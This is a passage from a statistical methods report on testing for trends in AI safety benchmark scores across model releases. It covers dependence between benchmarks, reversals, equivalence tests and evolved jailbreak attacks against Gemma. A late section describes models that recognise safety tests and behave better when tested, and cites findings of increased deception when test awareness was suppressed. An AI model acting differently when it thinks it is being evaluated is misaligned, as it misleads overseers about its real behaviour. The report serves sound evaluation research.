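The p-value of 0.47 requires more care than the earlier ones because the five benchmarks are not independent. They test the same twelve models, and one change in training can move several scores at once. If two benchmarks always moved together, including the second would double S without adding any evidence. Fan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between changes in truthfulness and changes in fairness across the eight transitions.

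Hydrologists have the same problem when a wet year affects every month. Hirsch and Slack handled it by estimating the covariances from the data and adding them to the variance of S. Release series are far too short for this adjustment, which is unreliable on records as short as about five years. Helsel, Mueller and Slack (2006), in *Computer Program for the Kendall Family of Trend Tests*, relay Hirsch and Slack's advice to use the adjusted p-value for records of more than ten years.

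A permutation test can account for the relation between benchmarks without estimating it. The analyst shuffles whole models rather than shuffling each benchmark separately. This keeps each model's five scores together, so every shuffled dataset preserves any relation between the benchmarks. This method produced the 0.47. The dependence makes little difference in this case, since treating the 20 short series as independent would have given about 0.41.

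In other designs the difference is very large. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) used multiple-choice scenarios to measure tendencies such as flattery and false balance. It compared an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and the newer model scored lower (better) on 26 of 30 measures. A one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.00003, but it treats the 30 measures as independent when they come from only four pairs of models. Swapping the labels "old" and "new" within each pair, for all measures at once, gives 16 possible arrangements. The observed one is the most favourable, so the one-sided p-value is 1/16 (about 0.06) and the two-sided value is 0.125.

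Bosnjakovic warns that repeated measurements of the same models make the study's pooled p-values too small. The result also depends on which models are paired. In three further comparisons, which the study classes as point releases within a generation, the newer model scored lower on only 12 of 22 measures. One of those pairs was Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which differ in size as well as age.

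### The same models in four countries

Testing models on users from several countries does not produce independent series either. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found 15,555 conversations about health in the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A Google language model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its lowest rating was 3 or below. The risk could be attributed to a particular version for the 14,420 conversations in which a single major model gave all the answers.

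| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The high-risk share rose at every step from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe the fall as limited to India and Nigeria, although their figures for GPT-5.2 are lower in all four countries. GPT-5.2 has the least data, with 30 to 282 conversations per country.

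For the first four versions, a regional Kendall test with countries as the sites would give an S of 24 out of 24 and a p-value of 0.000006. That p-value is meaningless as evidence of a trend across models, because there is only one series of four models. If GPT-5.1 happens to give riskier answers than GPT-5, it will probably do so in every country. Shuffling whole models gives a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, the same as for one country. The agreement between countries is good evidence that the differences between these versions are real, but it is not evidence about whether the next version will be riskier.

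The differences may also not come entirely from the models, because each version served different conversations at a different time, and people may have brought it different questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the order of the versions stayed the same after they adjusted for question type and country. Among 240 users who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, the high-risk share was 19.0 percent with the older model and 27.8 percent with the newer one. But they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of timing, and they conclude only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded.

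The scoring rule may also contribute to the increase. A conversation's rating is determined by its worst answer, so longer conversations are more likely to be rated high-risk. If each answer independently had a 5 percent chance of a low rating, 19 percent of conversations with four answers would be high-risk, compared with 26 percent of those with six. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may sustain longer conversations. If so, part of the increase could occur even if individual answers were no less safe. A rate per answer would help separate the effect of conversation length from a change in the safety of the answers.

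### How much each family should count

When families differ in length, adding up S across them gives the longest families most of the influence. A family of six releases contributes 15 comparisons, a family of four contributes six, and a family of two contributes one.

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) had this mix in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*. They gave models ten dilemmas, each setting two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little savings wants help with a resignation letter after a bad day at work, and the model can either write it or first suggest thinking it over. They presented each dilemma in 21 wordings, with the two options in both orders. The share of choices that favoured each value gave a five-number profile of the model.

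The trend analysis covers 22 versions from six families: six versions of GPT, four each of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and two each of Grok and DeepSeek. For each value, Mitic and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between version order and the value's weight. This is a rank correlation that, like tau, runs from −1 to 1. They multiplied each family's correlation by its number of steps and added the results. For autonomy, the calculation is:

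| Family | Versions | Correlation | Steps | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 6 | −0.94 | 5 | −4.7 |
| Gemini | 4 | −0.80 | 3 | −2.4 |
| Llama | 4 | −0.80 | 3 | −2.4 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.60 | 3 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | −1.00 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Grok | 2 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Total | | | | −11.3 |

The overall test statistic sums the absolute values of the five totals. Mitic and colleagues randomly shuffled the order of versions within each family 200,000 times, keeping each model's profile intact, and compared the observed statistic with the shuffled ones (p = 0.013). After a Bonferroni correction for the five values, the decline in autonomy (p = 0.013) and the rise in equity (p = 0.023) were significant. The weight on safety rose in four of the six families, but its trend was not significant. The lower weight on autonomy means that newer models defer less often to the user's own decision,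 which is not clearly a loss or a gain in safety.

When every family counts equally, the p-value rises from 0.013 to 0.18. Mitic and colleagues attribute this to Grok and DeepSeek, which have only two versions each, so their correlations can only be −1 or 1. If version order had no effect, the variance of a Spearman correlation would be 1 divided by the number of steps between versions. Grok and DeepSeek would then supply 62 percent of the random variation in an equally weighted total, which supports this explanation. Without those two families, equal weighting gives a p-value of 0.0068. The result therefore holds without GPT's extra weight, provided that families with only two versions get little weight.

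Weighting by steps gives GPT 31 percent of the total weight (5/16). With the regional Kendall test, GPT would account for 15 of the 35 comparisons, or 43 percent, and half of the variance of S. This much influence is reasonable if all the families share one trend, because the longest family then provides the most information about it. If the question is whether most developers are moving in the same direction, one developer with many releases should not decide the answer. An analyst has to choose between these questions before seeing the scores, for the same reason as with the tolerance.

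The choice of families matters in the same way. Leaving out Grok, the only family in which autonomy gained weight, lowers the overall p-value from 0.013 to 0.0019. Mitic and colleagues report the full result first and the result without Grok as a sensitivity check. Reporting only the lower p-value would have left out the strongest evidence against a shared trend.

### Opposite trends that cancel

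Hirsch and colleagues warned that their seasonal test can miss strong trends if some months rise while others fall. The same problem occurs with XSTest in the open-model audit. Yi's score rose from 51.6 to 74.7 and Qwen's fell from 74.2 to 63.7, and each family's middle release scored between the other two. Both changes are far larger than the estimated noise, but their contributions to S, 3 and −3, cancel. Mistral's −1 and Gemma's 1 also cancel, so the total is zero, the p-value is 1, and the pooled test detects neither change.

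RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, describes a test by van Belle and Hughes for trends that differ between seasons. With families in place of seasons, and the same number of releases in each, the test squares each family's S, adds the squares, and subtracts the square of the total S divided by the number of families. For XSTest that is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 20. Of the 1,296 possible orderings, 206 give a value at least that large, so the p-value is 0.16. With three releases per family, even perfectly consistent trends in opposite directions may not be enough to show that the families differ. Publishing each family's S beside the total takes no extra calculation and lets readers see the disagreement.

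Results can also cancel out across benchmarks. In the same audit, Gemma has an S of 3 on ToxiGen and −3 on TruthfulQA. Adding them gives zero, which hides the possibility that newer versions handle toxic statements better but repeat more misconceptions. Benchmarks should be combined only if a gain on one can reasonably make up for a loss on another.

### A changing mix of models

Some studies pool models without grouping them by family. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. It gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. On average, the models' responses violated medical ethics 54.4 percent of the time. Newer models tended to violate medical ethics less often, with a Spearman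 correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate.

With 72 models, chance is an unlikely explanation. But this correlation compares every model with every other, so a new Claude model with a lower violation rate than an old Llama model counts as evidence of improvement. The median violation rate was 23.7 percent for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8 percent for the 46 open-weight ones. If proprietary models make up more of the recent releases in the sample, the pooled correlation will show improvement even if no developer improved. The correlation was weaker within each group, at −0.40 for proprietary models (p = 0.041) and −0.46 for open-weight ones (p = 0.0012). The mix of models therefore probably explains some of the overall correlation, though violations still declined in both groups.

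A regression on 45 open-weight models separated the effect of release date from that of model size. Models released one standard deviation later had violation rates about 13 points lower, and size had a similar effect. But the 45 models are not independent observations. Several are medical versions of other models in the sample, built on Llama, Qwen or Gemma, and may inherit much of the original's behaviour.

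Nakao and Takemoto describe a consistent fall in violations within the Claude and GPT families, and a weaker or non-monotonic pattern within families such as Gemini and Qwen. A buyer deciding whether to upgrade from one Gemini model to the next would learn little from the correlation across all 72 models.

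## When do these tests mislead, and which methods do better?

A high p-value from a trend test doesn't show that nothing changed. Suppose five successive releases refuse 70, 84, 66, 82 and 72 percent of 500 harmful prompts. The score rises between the earlier and later release in five of the ten possible pairs and falls in the other five, so the Mann-Kendall statistic S is 0 and the p-value is 1. Yet the models clearly differ, because if all five had the same true refusal rate, scores this far apart would occur in fewer than one in a trillion repeats.

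### Two null hypotheses

"No trend" can mean that every model has the same true score and all the differences are noise, or that true scores differ between models but are unrelated to release order. The five scores above rule out the first hypothesis and are consistent with the second.

To test the first hypothesis with published totals, the analyst squares each score's distance from the overall average, divides by the variance that noise alone would produce, and adds up the results. The sum for these five models is 65, compared with about 4 expected if they were equally safe.

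If all the models answered the same questions, a repeated-measures analysis of variance (ANOVA) is more sensitive than an analysis that ignores the shared questions, for the same reason that a paired comparison is. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, applied it to six small open models that answered the same 1,497 questions and scored from 23.8 to 29.1 percent. The p-value for the hypothesis that the models were equally good was 0.0005, compared with 0.013 when the analysis ignored the shared questions. A single overall test also avoids the extra false alarms that come from testing every pair. In simulations of four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the 0.05 level found at least one difference 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the ANOVA.

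The ANOVA would give the same p-value if the six models were listed in any other order, so it doesn't test for a trend.

Which hypothesis matters depends on the claim. A buyer asking whether the newest model is safer than the oldest needs to rule out only measurement noise, because the question is about those two models. Someone who says that a developer's models are getting safer is usually also making a prediction about the next release, so they need evidence that scores depend on release order.

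### Models that inherit from their predecessors

The exact p-value assumes that every ordering of the scores is equally likely if there is no trend. That assumption fails if successive models resemble each other. Developers reuse training data and methods, so a model that refuses unusually often will probably have a successor that does too.

In the extreme case, each release keeps its predecessor's true score and adds a change that is equally likely to be up or down. Without measurement noise, all four steps in a series of five releases go the same way one time in eight, which raises the false-alarm rate from 1.7 percent to 12.5 percent. If all four steps are up, the last model really is safer than the first, but it is a mistake to infer that something keeps pushing the scores up.

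Weaker dependence between successive values leads to fewer false detections of a trend. *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* reports simulations of series without a trend, in which each value had a fixed correlation with the one before. The table shows how often a one-sided Mann-Kendall test at the 0.05 level falsely detected a rise.

| Correlation between neighbours | 10 measurements | 1,000 measurements |
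|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| −0.2 | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.6 | 18.3% | 20.6% |

Positive correlation remains a problem in longer series. With five releases and a correlation of 0.6, the two-sided exact test has a false-alarm rate of about 6 percent. According to *Re-evaluation of the Power of the Mann-Kendall Test for Detecting Monotonic Trends*, positive correlation also makes real trends easier to miss because it adds to the random variation in S.

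Hydrologists have two main remedies. The first, which Hamed and Rao proposed in 1998, multiplies the variance of S by a correction factor:

1 + 2/[n(n − 1)(n − 2)] × Σ (n − k)(n − k − 1)(n − k − 2) rₖ

Here rₖ is the correlation between the ranks of values k places apart, after subtracting the Theil-Sen trend. Butler (2015), in *Mann-Kendall for autocorrelated data*, generated 100 strongly correlated values with no trend. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.00007. The correction multiplied the variance by 3.5 and raised the p-value to 0.03, which would still be a false alarm at the usual threshold.

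For five releases, the factor simplifies to 1 + 0.8r₁ + 0.2r₂. If r₁ were 0.6 and r₂ 0.36, the factor would be 1.55, and the approximate p-value for the invented series would rise from 0.03 to 0.08. But five scores are too few to estimate r₁. Without ties, the estimate from the ranks of five values can't exceed 0.4, whatever the true correlation, and it averages −0.2 when the scores are independent. Hamed and Rao advise using only statistically significant correlations. With five scores, that means a correlation of at least about 0.88 in either direction, so their rule would never lead to a correction. For the invented series, the correlations can't be calculated at all, because subtracting the trend leaves five identical values.

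The second remedy, prewhitening, subtracts from each value the part that its predecessor predicts:

Yₜ = Xₜ − r₁Xₜ₋₁

Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, found that prewhitening restores the correct false-alarm rate when there is no trend. A real trend inflates the estimate of r₁, and prewhitening then removes part of the trend. They recommend subtracting the trend, prewhitening what remains, adding the trend back and then running the test. They also found that the variance correction left far too many false alarms in series of 20 and 50 values. A more basic problem for release series is that prewhitening loses the first score, because the first release has no predecessor. Five scores become four, and four can never give a significant result in a two-sided test.

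*Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* offers a newer version of the test that estimates the dependence from the ranks, but the test's guarantee applies only to long series. In one simulation with 50 values and a correlation of −0.6, the false-alarm rate was 19 percent.

With only a handful of releases, analysts should report how much dependence between scores would change the result. An analyst who reports a p-value of 0.017 assuming independence can add that such a result would occur about 6 percent of the time if successive scores had a correlation of 0.6, and 12.5 percent of the time if the scores followed a random walk.

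Smoothing makes scores depend on each other even if the original scores were independent. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020), in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, studied warning signs of ecological collapse, which researchers calculate over overlapping stretches of data. The larger the overlap, the more often a high tau appeared by chance. The same problem arises if a tracker publishes three-release averages. Seven independent scores give five such averages, and each average exceeds the one before whenever the newly added score exceeds the one it replaced. By chance, the five averages will rise at every step or fall at every step one time in 12, or 8.3 percent of the time. The test should always use the original scores.

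Unlike shared training, which makes a trend harder to establish, shared questions make comparisons more precise. The errors they cause move every model's score in the same direction and largely cancel when one score is subtracted from another, as in a paired comparison.

### Scores with very different errors

Suppose the first four releases in the invented series score 70, 72, 74 and 76 percent as before, but the evaluator has only 50 prompts for release E, which refuses 34 of them, or 68 percent. The standard error of that score is 6.6 points, more than three times the others, but the Mann-Kendall test gives it the same weight. Because E scores below all four earlier releases, S drops from 10 to 2 and the p-value is 0.82.

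Weighted regression accounts for the standard errors by weighting each score by 1/SE² when fitting a line. For these five scores, ordinary regression finds a slope of exactly zero, while weighted regression finds a slope of 1.6 points per release (standard error 0.8, 95 percent interval about 0 to 3.3). The scores therefore give some support for a rise, which the ordinary methods don't detect.

That interval assumes that the true scores lie exactly on a line, so that measurement noise is the only source of scatter. The true scores of real models also depart from the trend. The usual solution is to add the variance of these departures, τ², to each score's squared standard error. If true scores in the original invented series typically fall 3 points from the line (τ = 3), the standard error of the slope rises from 0.6 to 1.1 points and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.2 to 4.2. Five releases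 give only a rough estimate of τ, so the analyst should show the result for several plausible values.

An evaluator who prefers to use ranks can run a simulation instead. Each run draws a score for every release from that release's error distribution, such as the Beta distribution described earlier, and calculates S from the five draws. The spread of S over several thousand runs shows how much the result depends on measurement error. With 50 prompts for release E, E scores above A in nearly four runs in ten, so its last place is far from certain.

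The published scores already contain noise and the simulation adds more, which pulls the simulated S towards zero, so the simulated values do not give a p-value. For the invented series, the simulated S averages about 7.5, compared with an observed value of 10.

Unequal errors also distort the false-alarm rate, because a very noisy score tends to land at the top or bottom. If the newest of five equally safe models has a far larger measurement error than the others, its score will be highest about half the time and lowest about half the time. The chance of a perfectly ordered series, in either direction, then rises from 1.7 percent to 4.2 percent, or 1 in 24. If the middle release is the noisy one, perfect order almost never occurs and the test loses nearly all its power.

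### When the test changes partway through

GPT-4 scored 49 percent on the original WorkBench, a test of AI agents on office tasks, and 57 percent on the corrected version. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) attributes the whole gain to the corrections. They changed the answer key or wording of 8 percent of tasks and affected the grading of up to 14 percent.

A shift of that size can produce a false trend. Suppose six equally safe models are tested on 500 prompts each, and the test becomes 8 points easier after the third model. Almost all of the nine comparisons between a model tested before the change and one tested after it will show a rise, adding about 9 to S. The six comparisons between models tested on the same version then bring S to the required 13 in about 14 percent of repeats.

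The best remedy is to run the old models on the new test. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, shows how to do this without rerunning everything. When its maintainers changed the format of nine questions, they reran all 25 models on only those nine. When they later corrected the answer key for one question, they regraded the stored replies without running any model. Stored replies are just as useful when the grader changes, because even small changes to its instructions can shift scores. In Zhang's experiment with 12 sets of grading instructions, differences in surface phrasing alone moved a model's harmful-response rate by an average of 10.8 points.

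Sometimes a new model can't be compared on every task. *V³AST-Bench* kept only the combinations of task and supporting software on which both generations had complete results and were capable enough to do the work. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to tasks that both models can handle. In a longer series, the tasks that every release can handle may be few and easy.

If a developer has withdrawn the old models and their replies weren't saved, an evaluator can use models that took both versions of the test to estimate the effect of the change. An estimate from a single model is unreliable because the effect can differ widely between models, as it did on *AIR-BENCH Live*.

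The remaining option is to compare only models that took the same version and add up S across versions, as with separate families. This avoids the bias but discards most of the comparisons. Six releases split evenly between two versions give six comparisons instead of 15. Even if the later model scores higher in all six, the two-sided p-value is 0.056.

### Reversals

A series that rises and then falls can have an S near zero even if every step is much larger than the noise. For example, scores of 70, 78, 86, 78.4 and 70.4 percent have an S of 2 and a p-value of 0.82. With 500 prompts per model, each of the four steps is at least 2.9 standard errors, above the 2.5 required for significance after a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

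To detect reversals, an analyst should therefore plot the scores and test the individual steps with such a correction. It also helps to examine the scores for each type of harm, not just the average. For the four Gemma generations, where S was −2, Mitra found that scores for different types of harm changed in different ways.

| Evolved attacks that drew harmful answers | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
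|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 70% | 47% | 83% | 2% |
| Misinformation | 7% | 17% | 80% | 53% |
| All types | 21% | 19% | 34% | 12% |

Gemma 4 is the safest generation overall, but attacks seeking misinformation succeeded against it far more often than against either of the first two generations. Some of these figures vary widely between the three searches, so only the largest differences are informative. Mitra also points out that Gemma 3 was the first Gemma generation to process images, which may have disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 processes images too, so that can't be the whole explanation.

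An upward trend may also reverse later. *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* describes a sequence that rises at nearly every step but falls in the long run because its rare drops are so large. If a product line gains 1 point at each of nine successive releases and then loses 15, a test on the ten scores before the drop would show a perfect upward trend. No method that uses only past scores could have ruled out the drop.

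### Showing that safety has not declined

For Kimi K2, one of Li and colleagues' nine pairs of agents, the change in the violation rate was not significant, but the data are also compatible with an increase of 12 points.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. Under its registered plan, the study will not "interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". To support a claim of equal performance, the analyst has to reject the null hypothesis that the compressed model is worse by at least some margin.

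A non-inferiority test checks in one direction only, whether a new release is worse than the old one by less than a chosen margin. Suppose release E refused 78 percent of 500 prompts and a new release, F, refuses 77 percent. The evaluator decided in advance that a drop of 5 points would matter. F passes if the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent interval, which is F's rate minus E's rate minus 1.645 standard errors, is above −5 points.

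| How the evaluator measured E and F | Standard error | Lower limit | Within 5 points? | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 2.6 points | −5.3 | No | No |
| Same prompts, one answer each | 1.8 points | −4.0 | Yes | No |
| Same prompts, five answers each | 1.1 points | −2.8 | Yes | Yes |

None of these measurements would show a significant difference between E and F, but they support very different statements about safety.

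The usual equivalence test is a pair of one-sided tests (TOST), which must reject both a decrease and an increase as large as the margin. In practice, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely inside the margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applied TOST to all 28 pairs of eight models that scored near the ceiling, using a margin of 5 points, with 3 and 7 points as checks.

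A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how safety scores change when software around a model splits up its work or prompts it to reason in steps. It used an equivalence margin of 2 points, the smallest difference judged likely to affect a deployment decision. One setup, ReAct, had a significant overall effect (p = 0.017) that was within the margin. Of 12 comparisons on separate benchmarks, four met the standard for equivalence. According to the study, a fixed margin, like a fixed tolerance, means different things at different score levels.

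Researchers have to set the margin for an equivalence test before they see the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculated the smallest margin each result could meet, and describes these figures as exclusion bounds, not evidence of equivalence. One estimate was close to zero, at −0.08 standard deviations, but its bound was 0.43, so the study treats that result as inconclusive.

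Differences below the bound can accumulate over repeated generations, according to the same study. Every model in a release series can therefore pass a test against its predecessor while safety steadily declines. A series that loses 1 point per release could pass a test with a 5-point bound ten times in a row and end up 10 points worse. The evaluator should also compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the safest earlier release.

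Small margins require many prompts. Suppose E and F are equally safe, and the evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of showing that F is less than 2 points worse. The test needs about 5,300 prompts per model if each model gets a separate set, or about 2,600 if both get the same set and the paired error is as in the table.

A claim that a whole series is flat needs to be checked the same way. If five releases each scored 74 percent on a separate set of 500 prompts, the estimated slope would be zero, with a standard error of 0.6 points per release. The 90 percent interval would still include a decline of 1 point per release, or 4 points from first to last.

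### What question-level results add

An evaluator who has every graded answer can test for a trend with far more data than five scores. The Jonckheere-Terpstra test computes S from individual answers instead of scores. It compares every pair of answers from different releases, adding 1 if the later release's answer has the higher grade and subtracting 1 if it has the lower. The test assumes that the answers are independent, so it suits models that received different prompts.

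For the invented series, S is 100,000, which is 3.2 standard deviations from zero. The p-value is 0.0013, compared with 0.017 for the Mann-Kendall test. The extra power comes from knowing how precise each score is.

The Page test is for releases that all answered the same prompts. For each prompt, the analyst ranks the releases by grade, multiplies each rank by the release's place in the series and adds up the products. If releases A and B answer a harmful request and C, D and E refuse it, A and B share the rank 1.5 and the others share the rank 4. The total is 1.5 × (1 + 2) + 4 × (3 + 4 + 5), or 52.5. Random order would give 45 on average, so this prompt is evidence of a rise. A prompt that all five refuse gives 45 and has no effect.

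Both tests have counterparts that ignore order: the Kruskal-Wallis test for separate prompts and the Friedman test for shared prompts. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) used Kruskal-Wallis to compare three OpenAI models on simulated mental-health conversations. Each model produced 700 responses in 70 conversations, and the study used the 70 conversation averages because responses within one conversation are not independent. The result could show that the models differed, but not that the differences followed the order of release.

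Jonckheere-Terpstra and Page test the null hypothesis that all the models behave the same, so they often find a trend when true refusal rates vary from release to release without one. Suppose the true rates scatter around 74 percent with a standard deviation of 4 points. With five releases and 500 prompts each, Jonckheere-Terpstra finds a trend 39 percent of the time. With 5,000 prompts each, it finds one 76 percent of the time, because more prompts make the differences between models easier to detect and some direction always fits those differences best. Mann-Kendall finds a trend 1.7 percent of the time in both cases.

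*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) describes an older form of this error, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In a thought experiment from the 1960s, a researcher compares how well people perform a task on randomly chosen nouns and verbs. Even if the difference between those words is significant, a second researcher who draws different words may not find it. Claims about a developer's progress face the same problem, with releases in place of words. Testing on more prompts measures these five models more precisely but provides almost no information about others the developer might have released.

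A mixed-effects model keeps the two kinds of variation apart:

score = baseline + slope × release number + model effect + question effect + noise

The model effect is a release's own departure from the trend, and its standard deviation is τ. Mandujano Reyes estimates a separate fixed value for each model, which is right for ranking particular models. For a trend, the model effects have to be random, so that the analysis treats the releases as a sample of what the developer might produce. The squared standard error of the slope is then:

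(τ² + SE²) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here SE is the standard error of one score and x is the release number. More prompts reduce SE but do not change τ. The table uses a τ of 4 points and the scores' usual errors. Its last column gives the smallest estimated slope that would be significant at the two-sided 0.05 level.

| Releases | Prompts per model | Standard error of the slope | Slope needed, in points per release |
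|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 500 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Adding two releases helps far more than using ten times as many prompts. But the method assumes a straight-line trend, normally distributed model effects and no dependence between neighbouring releases, and none of these assumptions can be checked with a short series. Standard software may also understate the error when there are few models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, puts the actual false-alarm rate at 8 to 12 percent, instead of the intended 5 percent, for comparisons of 11 to 20 models.

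Leaving out question effects can also inflate the standard error. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a statistical model with an effect for each subject area but none for individual questions. The standard error of a difference was 1.57 points, about the same as if the AI models had answered different questions. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30.

### When models recognise the test

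All these methods test only whether a score is changing. If newer models are better at recognising safety tests, their scores can rise steadily, with tiny errors, while their behaviour in ordinary use stays the same.

Suppose every release refuses 95 percent of the harmful requests it recognises as tests and 60 percent of the rest. If the five releases recognise 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of the prompts as tests, they will score 70.5, 74, 77.5, 81 and 84.5 percent. S is 10 and the p-value is 0.017, but the refusal rate for harmful requests that never look like tests is 60 percent in every release.

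There is evidence for both parts of this example. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell evaluations from real use with 79 percent accuracy, up from 68 percent for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representation of being tested, unprompted deception and cooperation with misuse both increased moderately. The result is hard to interpret, because suppressing one unrelated pattern reduced the model's remarks about being tested by about as much. Anthropic also found no increase in outward misaligned behaviour. The size of the effect on published scores is therefore unknown.

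It is hard to measure whether a model recognises a test and to adjust its scores for that. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring this recognition in open models and found that they barely agreed, so a trend in one measure is weak evidence of a trend in the others. The results fell into three loosely related groups: whether a model's behaviour shows that it has detected a test, whether its internal state shows this, and how much safety-related wording changes its answers.

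A more direct remedy is to rewrite each test prompt to resemble an ordinary request, and run both versions on every release. The study recommends such rewrites, along with varied templates and control changes that shouldn't affect behaviour. If scores rise on the original prompts but not on the rewritten ones, the improvement may be limited to prompts that models can recognise as tests.

Attack-based tests can also become less informative with age. Mitra replayed the attacks evolved against each Gemma generation on the other three. The replayed attacks drew harmful answers only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the time, far less often than attacks evolved against the model itself. If an evaluator keeps reusing the attacks found against the first release, the success rate will probably drop at the second release even if a new search would break that model just as easily. For such tests, evaluators should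 keep the search procedure and its budget constant and search for new attacks against every model.

### Matching the method to the data

The table assumes that the evaluator has used the same test throughout unless a row says otherwise.

| Data or claim | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four releases | Test individual steps, and the first release against the last, with a correction for multiple tests | No two-sided trend test can reach 0.05 on the scores alone |
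| Five or more scores without error bars | Exact Mann-Kendall test | Low power; assumes independent releases with similar errors |
| Five or more scores with known, unequal errors | Weighted regression with several values of τ; simulation as a check | Assumes a straight line; τ is poorly known |
| Neighbouring releases probably resemble each other | Report false-alarm rates for several assumed correlations | Corrections need dozens of values or more |
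| The test or grader changed | Rerun old models or regrade stored replies; otherwise compare only within versions | Old models may be unavailable; splitting the series costs power |
| Scores rise and then fall | Overall test for differences, then corrected tests of each step | Doesn't predict the next release |
| Claim that a new model is no less safe | Non-inferiority test against its predecessor and a fixed reference | Needs a margin set in advance and often thousands of prompts |
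| Question-level results, different prompts for each model | Jonckheere-Terpstra test | Applies only to the models tested |
| Question-level results, same prompts for all models | Page test for the models tested; mixed-effects model for the developer's trend | The mixed model needs many releases |
| Models may recognise the test | Run original and realistic versions of each prompt on every release | The rewritten prompts may still be recognisable |
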